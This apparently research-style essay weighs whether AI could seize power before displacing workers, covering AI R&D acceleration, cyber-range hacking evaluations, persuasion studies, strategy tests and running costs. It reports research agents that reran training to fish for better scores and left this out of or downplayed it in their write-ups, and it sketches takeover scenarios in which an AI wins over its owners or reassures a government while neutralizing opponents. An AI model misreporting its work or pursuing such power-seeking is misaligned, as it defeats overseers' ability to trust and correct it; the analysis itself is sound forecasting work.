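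AI improves through better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to contribute half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

She then assumes that researchers and experiments matter equally to the pace of research. Without more computing power for experiments, researchers would have to work four times as fast to double that pace and nine times as fast to triple it.

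Lastly, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. A company has to keep increasing its research effort just to maintain the new pace, but it can't hire people much faster than before, so AI has to supply the increase. Cotra estimates that the speedup needed today is perhaps ten times, as if each researcher could work ten days in every calendar day, though she stresses that the figure is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times from using internal models.

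The second of these steps greatly affects the answer. If researchers and experiments are given equal weight, making research 2.5 times as fast would require researchers to work about 12 times as fast under Erdil and Barnett's assumption, compared with about six times under Cotra's. Making research three times as fast would require them to work about 26 times as fast, compared with nine under Cotra's assumption. So if experiments are as hard to replace as Erdil and Barnett think, either AI is helping Anthropic's researchers more than Cotra estimates or it caused less of the acceleration than METR guessed.

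### Evidence of slower progress

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI is taking over some parts of the work. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the lab credited to more computing power and organizational investment. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, said AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

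Public data on progress don't show much acceleration either. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined several long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, including contests to train a small language model or an image classifier as quickly as possible. Some recent records were set using AI, but none of the trends clearly steepened. The discovery of mathematical results and software vulnerabilities, however, had sped up. METR found the lack of a clear speedup in algorithms puzzling, because researchers had already shown that a simple AI system could improve on the best known solutions to several optimization problems at trivial cost.

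Two other studies tested whether AI could do research by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The published method, which neither model had seen, trains an AI by having it learn from its own mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips and no internet access.

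Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, while Fable 5's did not improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol's figure was 35%, but its method made training much slower and seems to have been copied from earlier work. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left its reruns out. Someone would have to check everything such an AI reported, so it would save less time.

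These models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the human paper, got the best score by partly rebuilding the paper's method, but it fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method and gave up after several failed experiments.

The second study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), tested an agent on whole research projects. The researchers took the main question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional money for experiments and full web access. The papers' original authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

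The human reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had suggested directions that impressed the reviewers. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They also spent less than half of their budget for running the model. Dozens of rounds of AI review had already identified many of the problems the human reviewers raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

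Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agent software could also have held the model back, so the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan are known skeptics of explosive AI progress. They acknowledge in their summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that this could have influenced the study, and say they sought out collaborators who disagreed with them.

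### How all these results can be true

Epoch AI lists more than sixty AI research tasks in six categories. AI is much better at some of these tasks than at others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise describes the performance of the company's coding agents as uneven.

| Part of the work | How well AI does it alone |
|---|---|
| Writing code | Well enough that it writes most new code at some companies, though people review it |
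| Running experiments to improve a fixed score | Often very well, and sometimes better than experts |
| Inventing a new method and showing that it works | Poorly in Epoch AI's test, with misleading reports of the results |
| Deciding what to study, what would count as an answer and when to start again | Poorly in both of Kirgis's projects |

A researcher who makes the decisions and gives the rest to AI can therefore get far more done, even though the same AI would fail if left alone for a week. METR measured what people and AI achieve together, while Epoch AI and Kirgis tested AI by itself. METR's index also measures performance on well-specified tasks, where a computer can often check the answer and AI is most useful for improving other AI. Progress on these tasks might become twice as fast while judgment kept improving at its old pace.

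Google's figures are also compatible with one another, because AI can write nearly all of a code change that still needs a person to say what it should do or to correct a mistake. DeepMind may also be getting less help from AI than Anthropic, or may be measuring that help differently.

But it is hard to combine a tenfold speedup with the need for human judgment. If choosing questions and judging results used to take 20% of a researcher's time, and AI can't help with them, the researcher can become at most five times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. For a tenfold speedup, those tasks must have taken no more than 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same general point by citing Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a job that nobody can speed up limit the speed of the whole job.

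AI may help with judgment more than the two studies suggest, because Anthropic's staff use internal models and Kirgis tested an older one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that even public models' abilities in this area are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. Cheap AI labor can also make up for some poor judgment, since a researcher might test twenty mediocre ideas instead of trying to choose the best one, but that uses more computing power, which is already scarce. Alternatively, Anthropic's staff may overestimate how much AI helps them.

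### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR published its assessment, the group behind *AI 2027* revised its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. A company with such an AI would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that by the end of 2027 AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, by which they mean that it could automate all white-collar work.

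This was a large change. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest, had put a 50% chance on one arriving before 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had given forecasts for an easier milestone, AI so good at programming that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median date was mid-2028, and Lifland's was mid-2030. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher before either date.

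METR's estimate was the biggest single reason. Lifland and his co-authors calculate that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is roughly what one gets by adding 80% of METR's extra 0.9 to the original pace. On their reckoning, this puts reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November. They then estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

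| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how fully AI automates its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each point on the capabilities index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
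| Use a simple model of the feedback loop by Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-times speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These methods agree more closely than independent evidence would, because several rely on reports by Anthropic or its staff and on the same recent speedup. The earliest date also depends heavily on METR's guess. If progress were only 1.4 times as fast as before, and AI had caused half of the increase, the speedup from AI would be 1.2 times instead of 1.7. The full model also gives a later date when its runs must have a speedup of 1.2 times in May, because the speedup has then been growing more slowly than in most of the other runs.

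The 80% is the hardest number for outsiders to check, but a 2027 date doesn't depend entirely on it, because the straight-line method reaches 2027 even if automation doesn't speed up progress any further. I think the weakest step is from benchmark scores to research taste. METR measured faster progress on well-specified tasks, while a superhuman AI researcher would have to decide which questions are worth studying and when to abandon an approach. In the typical run of the full model that fits METR's estimate, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. The agents that Kirgis and his colleagues tested had nothing close to that. Better internal models may have caught up since, but the published evidence doesn't show it.

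Lifland and his co-authors published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they warn that their modeling may contain errors. They had also not worked out why their previous model was so wrong. Cotra uses a simpler argument to reach a similar conclusion, that naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That requires AI to keep increasing researchers' speed faster than new ideas become harder to find, despite the limited supply of chips for experiments.

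If the forecasts are right, AI will be able to do all AI research before it can do most paid work, because most of the world's workers do physical work. AI could become able to seize power between those two points if a superhuman AI researcher can quickly give AI the other skills a takeover needs. But if judgment takes many more years to automate, AI research will depend on people for longer. Companies would meanwhile keep selling AI that writes, codes and analyzes data, and that AI could become able to do much of the world's office work before it could run AI research without people.

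## How AI performs at hacking and strategy compared with ordinary paid work

An AI that could run AI research by itself would still need other skills to seize power, such as hacking and long-range strategy. Evaluators have studied hacking closely, and in 2026 AI became very good at it. They have hardly begun to test long-range strategy. Most paid work needs neither skill at a high level, but much of it needs things AI still does badly, such as using design software or handling an unusual road closure.

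### Breaking into networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether AI models can break into them without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a small network with weak defenses. AISI found that a newer version soon completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and completed a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

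AISI has since built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), another British government body. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger security controls and no way in planted by AISI. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released less than three months before GPT-6 Astra, failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

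A real attack on a well-run company would be harder. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI switched off one standard protection because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services. AISI also disabled the safeguards that normally limit what the models will do. The missing security team is the most important of these differences for a takeover, because governments would fight back.

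OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework and one it had never given a model before (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had rated Sol "High" in cybersecurity, one level lower, and below "High" in AI self-improvement. On OpenAI's scale, Sol was therefore further along in hacking than in automating AI research, though it is unclear whether "High" means the same thing in both areas.

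Some of the best scores probably overstate the models' abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Older flaws may have appeared in its training data, so OpenAI also tested it on flaws from the previous three months, and its score fell to 39%. Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, up from Sol's 34. Irregular, a security company, ran those tests in cooperation with OpenAI.

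It is clearer how fast AI is improving at hacking than how good it is now. AISI estimates how long hacking tasks would take a human expert, then finds the longest ones that models complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its previous estimate of eight, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

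In July 2026 AISI estimated that models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the best models at hacking, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar figure in October. If that gap holds, defenders and criminals could both have a downloadable model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra by about April 2027. AISI warns, though, that its figure doesn't predict whether open models will match the best models' most recent jumps.

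A short lead in time can mean a large difference in what a model can do, at least in hacking. Sol and Astra came out less than three months apart, and one never got into Zero Energy while the other always did. Such short gaps are therefore weaker evidence than they might seem for Christiano's view that a developer slightly ahead of its rivals can't easily overpower them.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

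By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI but finds that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. Because the total doubled, a steady share means the number of exploited flaws also doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. The share doesn't measure the number of attacks, since criminals may use a flaw once or against thousands of victims.

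Software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In early November experts still saw no matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later Britain's NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Every weakness involved was already familiar, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent without giving the attackers new abilities.

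Many of these attackers use cheap open models, so their capabilities lag behind those AISI measures. AI may also help attackers sooner than defenders. The NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely. A defender who lets an AI change a hospital's network has to worry about breaking it, which is usually not a concern for an intruder.

Being able to enter any network would not be enough for an AI to rule a country. In Karnofsky's scenarios, it also needs money, allies and weapons, and people who notice an intrusion can disconnect machines or go back to using paper.

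### Freelance projects and office tasks

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete a freelance project well enough for a paying client. Its 240 projects come from professionals on the freelancing website Upwork and include product designs, animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. Half took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three human reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The reviewers agreed with one another about 94% of the time.

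When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, almost double the 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5 still failed on about five in six projects. Its redesign of an engagement ring, for example, was much better than earlier models' attempts, but reviewers still thought it looked unprofessional. Newer models have come out since then, so the best score today is probably higher.

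AI does much better on GDPval, a test from OpenAI that covers 44 occupations in large sectors of the American economy, from compliance officers to film editors. The AI has to produce the kind of document or file that each job involves. Experienced professionals then compare its version with a human expert's without knowing which is which, according to Dataconomy. In updated results, the professionals rated the best model's work at least as good as the expert's in about 74% of comparisons.

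Both tests count a tie as a success, so the scoring rule can't explain a gap this wide. Project length doesn't seem to explain it either, because the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. The most likely reason is the type of work. Most GDPval tasks involve writing reports, spreadsheets and slides, which language models produce easily. Many Remote Labor Index projects involve making video, audio or three-dimensional models, so the AI has to operate specialized programs and notice when the result looks wrong. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the three-dimensional model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

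Neither score measures the share of jobs that AI could do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve talking with the client, and its freelancers have already agreed on a brief. Office workers spend much of their day finding out what people want and tracking down missing files.

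How these scores compare with the hacking results depends on how hard each test is. Surge AI, which built a test of professional document work called GDP.pdf, notes that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on OpenAI's internal hacking challenges and 30.7% on GDP.pdf. But Sol never got into Zero Energy, and a harder hacking test paired with an easier office test would have reversed the result.

How much each score rose from Sol to Astra is a little more informative, because the tests stayed the same.

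| Test | Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Hacking, older flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Hacking, recent flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Hacking, real systems | 15% | 38% |
| Zero Energy (AISI) | Hacking, a simulated company network | No run | Every completed run |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |
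| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |

AI improved a great deal at hacking, but its AutomationBench scores also more than doubled. The smaller gains may depend on who runs the test. On public tasks from Agents' Last Exam, Snorkel AI gives Sol 30.3% and Astra 42.6%. These scores are lower than OpenAI's, but the gain is larger. So the results don't show AI improving rapidly at hacking while making no progress at ordinary work. But on a hard hacking test, AI went from complete failure to routine success within one generation of models, and nothing comparable has happened on the Remote Labor Index.

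### Driving

Driverless cars give some reason to doubt that AI will do physical jobs last. In November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

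On November 11 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. A human driver, even one with a worse safety record, would probably have understood what the police wanted. Waymo says nobody was hurt, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

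AI that is better than people on average therefore still can't do the whole job, because somebody has to handle the rare situations. Driving is also unusually well suited to AI for a physical job, because AI can drive a car without hands, and roads have markings and written rules. A parcel driver also carries boxes up the stairs and finds the right door, which Waymo's cars don't attempt.

### Why some skills come sooner

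Hacking suits the way companies train AI for much the same reasons as programming does. A program can check automatically whether an intruder gained control of a machine, so the AI can make millions of attempts and learn from each result. Security researchers publish the flaws they find, which gives the AI plenty of examples. Because the whole setting is digital, an evaluator can copy a network, let the AI wreck it and start again an hour later. The companies' push to automate their own research also makes AI better at hacking, because many programming skills are useful for finding security flaws.

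Design work lacks the first of these advantages. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the Remote Labor Index's human reviewers with an AI judge adjusted to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human reviewers had passed about 6%. Judging a floor plan properly requires opening it in professional software and looking around, and AI judges are bad at that for the same reasons AI workers are. Training a model with such a judge would often reward work that clients would reject.

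The contrast between skills may be weaker for work that consists of reading and writing. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how AI did on over 6,000 text tasks. They found little sign of "crashing waves", sudden jumps in a narrow set of tasks. AI was mostly getting better at many tasks at once. The study included only tasks that a language model could attempt in text, so it doesn't cover the visual and physical work where AI is furthest behind. But it suggests that AI able to plan and persuade well will probably also be able to do a lot of office work.

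### Persuasion

Persuasion has some of the same advantages as hacking. A researcher can ask people their opinion, have them talk to an AI for ten minutes, and ask again. Advertisers and political campaigns would pay for a model that was good at changing people's minds.

The largest experiment on AI persuasion is Hackenburg and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and giving them better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both mattered more than the model's size or tailoring its arguments to the listener. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Salvi and colleagues' *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) reports an experiment in which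 900 participants debated either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal information about its opponent, it was the more persuasive side 64% of the time, excluding ties.

These studies are careful, but they test a fairly easy kind of persuasion. The participants had volunteered for a short conversation on a question that most of them had little stake in, and nobody with the opposite view was trying to win them back. GPT-4's human rivals in the debates were ordinary members of the public. An AI trying to persuade an officer to disobey orders, or a minister to ignore security advisers for a year, would face people who could lose their careers and who had colleagues to consult. However, the models tested are now old, and today's may well be more persuasive. The large benefit of extra training also fits the explanation above, because persuasion in a short conversation is easy to measure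 and therefore easy to train.

### Strategy against people who fight back

The evidence on strategy is much thinner. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes Cicero, a Meta AI that played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players privately negotiate alliances and may break them. Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. Its opponents didn't know they were playing an AI and had no chance to study it beforehand. Diplomacy also has fixed rules, a small board and a clear winner.

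More recently, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that the player must work out without instructions. The next-best model in OpenAI's comparison scored 30.2%. This result is a large advance in learning how a new environment works, but the games don't include rivals who change their plans. Zero Energy required a day or two of sustained planning, but it also had no opponents. No accepted test measures long-range strategy against prepared opponents, so nobody knows how close AI is to the strategic ability that Bostrom thought a takeover would need.

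Such a test would be hard to build. Luck decides many contests, so an evaluator would need about 200 of them to tell a strategist who wins 60% of the time from one who wins half the time. With GPT-6.2 Astra, 200 runs of Zero Energy would cost around $34,000 and could all happen at once, but it would be infeasible to hold 200 year-long contests between an AI and a team of experienced generals, diplomats or executives.

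AI companies face the same problem in training, and they need many more attempts than an evaluator does. Records of real campaigns are plentiful, but they rarely show what would have happened if the loser had chosen differently. Opponents also learn, so a trick that fools a government this year may not work once newspapers have described it, whereas a software flaw doesn't change while the attacker studies it. The usual solution to slow feedback is to have AI practice against copies of itself, which worked very well in chess and Go. In politics or war, this first requires a simulation in which people behave realistically, and an AI could learn to exploit the simulation's mistakes.

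Most of the causes that favor hacking don't favor strategy. Business strategy may be an exception, because companies would pay a great deal for AI that could run a business against competitors, and businesses get monthly sales figures. AI that managed thousands of firms would produce the kind of feedback that strategists have always lacked. A model that has learned to plan long mathematical proofs may also plan other things better. But a strategist that never fundamentally changed course, like the research agents that Kirgis and his colleagues tested, would be easy to beat.

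Poor strategy would hold back takeover more than displacement, because few jobs involve outwitting determined enemies. Clumsy robots would hold back displacement more, since an AI with human helpers might not need robots at first to take over. The evidence of 2026 fits the order in *AI 2027*, where hacking skills arrive before political ones. AI may not have to become a brilliant strategist to take over if a lobbyist's political skill is enough, as *AI 2027* says, or if huge numbers of AIs can make up for ordinary ability, as Karnofsky argues.

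## Whether AI must be cheaper than people to displace them or to take over

Displacement capability depends on price as well as skill, because an AI that can do a job will not replace the person who does it if the AI costs more. For takeover, the AI only has to be cheap enough that somebody can afford it. An AI too expensive for ordinary jobs might still be able to seize power, so takeover capability could come before displacement capability because of cost alone.

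### Wage parity

A task reaches wage parity when it costs no more with AI, including checking and correction, than with a person. The condition is

cost per attempt / success rate + cost of checking ≤ cost of a person doing the task.

The formula divides by the success rate because failed attempts cost money too. An AI that succeeds a quarter of the time needs four attempts on average, and somebody has to check each one.

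Suppose a person paid $50 an hour takes four hours to prepare a set of accounts, which costs the employer $200. An AI costs $6 per attempt and gets the accounts right a quarter of the time. Someone on the same wage needs an hour to check each attempt. On average, the employer pays $24 for four attempts and $200 for four checks, or $224 in total. Using the AI therefore costs more than having the person do the work, even though one attempt costs only 3% as much.

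A lower price would hardly help. If the AI were free, the employer would still pay $200 for checking and save nothing. Raising the success rate to 50% would cut the total to $112. Trying the AI once and handing any failure to a person wouldn't help either, since the employer would pay $56 for a one in four chance of saving $200.

Real tasks can be less favorable to AI than the formula suggests. An AI may get a task wrong for the same reason every time, so retrying doesn't help, and a checker may miss an expensive mistake. Wages also vary across the jobs D-cap counts, which are most of the jobs in the world. The same four hours of work would cost only $8 from someone paid $2 an hour. People who face competition from AI might also accept lower pay, which would delay parity further.

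### What agents cost now

In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, compared AI agents with a software engineer who costs $120 an hour. He used a METR chart that plots spending against the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour on two-hour tasks. The older o3 cost $350 per hour at its limit of an hour and a half. Because the models fail half of these tasks, the formula doubles each figure before adding the cost of checking.

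Ord saw moderate evidence that models' hourly costs were rising as they took on longer tasks. If so, the task lengths in METR's trend would increasingly exceed those that employers could afford to automate. He warned that METR's prices for OpenAI's models were only estimates, and that the true costs could be several times lower.

His method probably overstates ordinary costs as well. It divides the most a model may spend on any task by the length of a task it completes half the time, but that maximum must be large enough to cover the longest and most expensive successes. Token counts from METR's tests, priced at public rates, suggest that recent models cost only about 3% as much as people on the tasks they complete near their limits. This share hasn't risen as models have improved. Failed attempts probably cost more than successful ones, but if they cost the same, including them at a 50%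 success rate would raise the figure only to about 6%. Hacking can also be cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical 15-hour intrusion into AISI's hardest network cost $168, or about $11 an hour.

For much digital work, running costs are already low, and the obstacles are AI's reliability and the need to check its work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on Epoch's own work tasks. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, and lower prices wouldn't change that.

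Some companies nevertheless spend more on AI than on staff. Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It'd Cost Them*, quotes Nvidia vice president Bryan Catanzaro as saying that computing cost his team far more than its employees did. A software engineer in Stockholm thought he probably spent more than his salary on Claude. Estrada (2026), in *McKinsey: Cheaper AI models, bigger AI bills*, reports that savings from lower token prices aren't reaching companies' bottom line. But a large bill doesn't show that AI costs more than a person for the same task, because engineers may run several agents at once on work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

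### Paying for one decisive use

There is no market wage for seizing a country, so an AI doesn't have to be cheaper than people to attempt it. Someone only has to be able to pay for the attempt. Kokotajlo describes two AIs that would be far too expensive for ordinary jobs but could still be dangerous.

The first, the adviser to a political faction, costs a million dollars a day, or about $42,000 an hour. That is more than 800 times a $50 hourly wage. At that price it would make no sense to use it to prepare accounts, but a government or a large AI company could easily afford it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $100 million a day.

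The second is the AI that a government builds in its country's largest computing centers. It costs $10,000 per hour of thought, 200 times a $50 hourly wage. In Kokotajlo's story it still neutralizes its opponents, perhaps by reassuring the government about safety. A thousand hours would cost $10 million, which is very little for a government. The economy changes slowly until the AI becomes much cheaper or more capable, so the point of no return could come while nearly everyone still had a job.

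A high price does restrict what such an AI can do. It depends on whoever pays for it, and an escaped copy would need $10,000 for every hour it spent thinking. It would do better to win over its owners than to escape, as it does in both of these cases. It would also have to be very capable, because a single AI with the skills of an average professional could not seize power.

A recent result shows why a high hourly cost can be worth paying. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a better way to attack HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that would remain secure against quantum computers. HAWK had already survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, it cuts the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a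 factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break, and no real system was at risk because nobody was using HAWK yet.

Several copies of the model worked together. Their supervisor, a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, mostly gave advice on managing the project. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, or $1,700 an hour. That is about 33 times a $50 hourly wage, but unlike accounts, which someone has to prepare every year, an attack has to be discovered only once, and anyone who knows it can then use it. An AI seeking power might likewise need only one new weapon or one way into a military network.

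### How fast the price is falling

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost four hundredths of a cent. If the cost of work like the HAWK attack fell 13-fold a year, it would drop from $1,700 to $50 an hour in

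log(33) / log(13) ≈ 1.4 years, or about 16 months.

This is only an illustration, because *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) bases its estimate on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and cryptographic research may not follow the same trend. The price also falls more slowly over time, from about 75-fold a year when AI first reaches a given score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

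The hourly figure is also a poor measure of what the AI's labor was worth, because it divides the cost by the 60 hours that elapsed, and a person might have needed far longer to find the attack. At $50 an hour, $100,000 pays for 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. If a human cryptographer would have needed more than that, the AI was already cheaper than a person for this task.

The cost of checking AI's work may fall much more slowly than the cost of running AI. In the same project, the model took a week to find a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, also for about $100,000. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. If they spent 300 hours on it at $120 an hour, checking cost $36,000, about a quarter of the total. If running the model cost 13 times less and checking cost the same, checking would make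 up more than four-fifths of the total. The HAWK attack was easier to verify because the researchers could run it from start to finish. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article called the cost of finished, checked work "the price of trust" and expected it to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

Other estimates of running costs are lower. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that list prices per token, adjusted for the models' capability, fell by only about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, and didn't fall at all in 2026. The table shows how long two high prices would take to fall to a $50 wage at each rate.

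| Estimate | Yearly fall | From $1,700 an hour | From $10,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | 16 months | 2 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold | 18–26 months | 2.3–3.3 years |
| Zhu | 40% | 7 years | 10 years |

Much of the difference arises because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu covers the whole range of models on sale. The price of any one model changes by only about 7% a year, and nearly all the savings come from switching to newer models. An employer who keeps switching to the cheapest adequate model might therefore see costs fall at closer to the faster rates. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task, but had data on only 14 of the 87 models behind the 13-fold estimate, too few to test it.

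The best AI is getting more expensive to run, even though the price of any given level of ability is falling. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks rose three- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. New abilities would therefore tend to appear first in expensive systems, as Kokotajlo assumed. This is compatible with METR's data, because newer models also complete longer tasks, for which a person would charge more.

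A chip shortage could keep AI expensive. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI, while the supply of memory limits how many chips manufacturers can make. The price of AI then depends on what the highest bidders will pay. A company that could use a chip to replace a $120-an-hour engineer would outbid one that wanted to replace a $15-an-hour clerk. AI would therefore take longer to match human wages in low-paid work, which includes most of the world's jobs. A developer that already owned its chips could still run one very expensive system on them.

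### Takeovers that need millions of copies

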